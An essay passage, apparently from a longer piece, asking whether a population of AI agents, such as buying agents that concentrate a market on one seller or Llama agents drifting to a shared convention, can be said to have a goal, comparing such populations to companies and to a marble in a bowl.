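| Owners dropping agents after late deliveries | Recovers | Does not recover | Does not recover |

Several of these causes could operate together, producing partial recoveries. Alder's sales would bring it ratings as well as faster deliveries. Allouah and colleagues found that agents favour products with more ratings, so reviews would need a similar experiment.

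### Can an ecosystem have a goal?

An observer might say that this market has the goal of concentrating on one seller, and experiments by Ashery and colleagues offer some support for that description. Llama 3.1 populations that started in complete agreement on Q switched to M without any added agents pushing for it. No agent had the objective of spreading M. Each was instructed to maximize its own points, and staying with Q would have earned just as many.

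If we describe such a population as aiming at M, we correctly predict that it will move to M from a different starting point and that it will be harder to move away from M than towards it. A developer who knew only the agents' instructions and first choices would not have expected either. Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers should test alignment in groups as well as in single agents. We also attribute goals to companies whose employees want different things, partly because a company can keep pursuing the same result as its staff change. An ecosystem that kept reaching the same result as its agents were replaced would resemble a company in that respect.

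But a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom from any side, and it has no goal. The same predictions follow from how agents respond to their last few rounds, so anyone who knows those responses gains nothing by also assuming that the population has a goal. A company also differs from the population because its managers compare results with a target and try another method when one fails. In the letter game, nothing keeps track of how many agents have adopted M, and if a researcher stopped M from spreading in the usual way, nothing would look for another way to spread it.

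On Moltbook, the agents' instructions explain both the flood of posts and its decline, and they show who could change the volume of posting. Saying that the agents' society aimed to fill its feed would have been misleading, because such a goal would have given no reason to expect daily posts to halve after the checklist changed.

The idea of a goal is most useful when an outcome keeps returning through different mechanisms. Suppose a regulator makes all the paper sellers deliver at the same speed, and Alder's share falls and stays low. The delivery loop then explains the concentration, and calling concentration the market's goal only renames the outcome. But suppose the market concentrates again because agents prefer sellers with more reviews, and after the regulator hides the review counts, it concentrates a third time because the largest seller can afford discounts. Someone who had predicted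 that the market would concentrate one way or another would have known something they could not have learned from any single mechanism.

Even then, the goal might belong to someone in particular. If Alder's managers noticed each fall in sales and found a new way to recover, the regulator should deal with Alder. The case that the market as a whole has a goal would be stronger if a different seller came to dominate each time and none of them had planned it. It would still be incomplete, because several independent loops could each push the market towards concentration without anything tracking the result.
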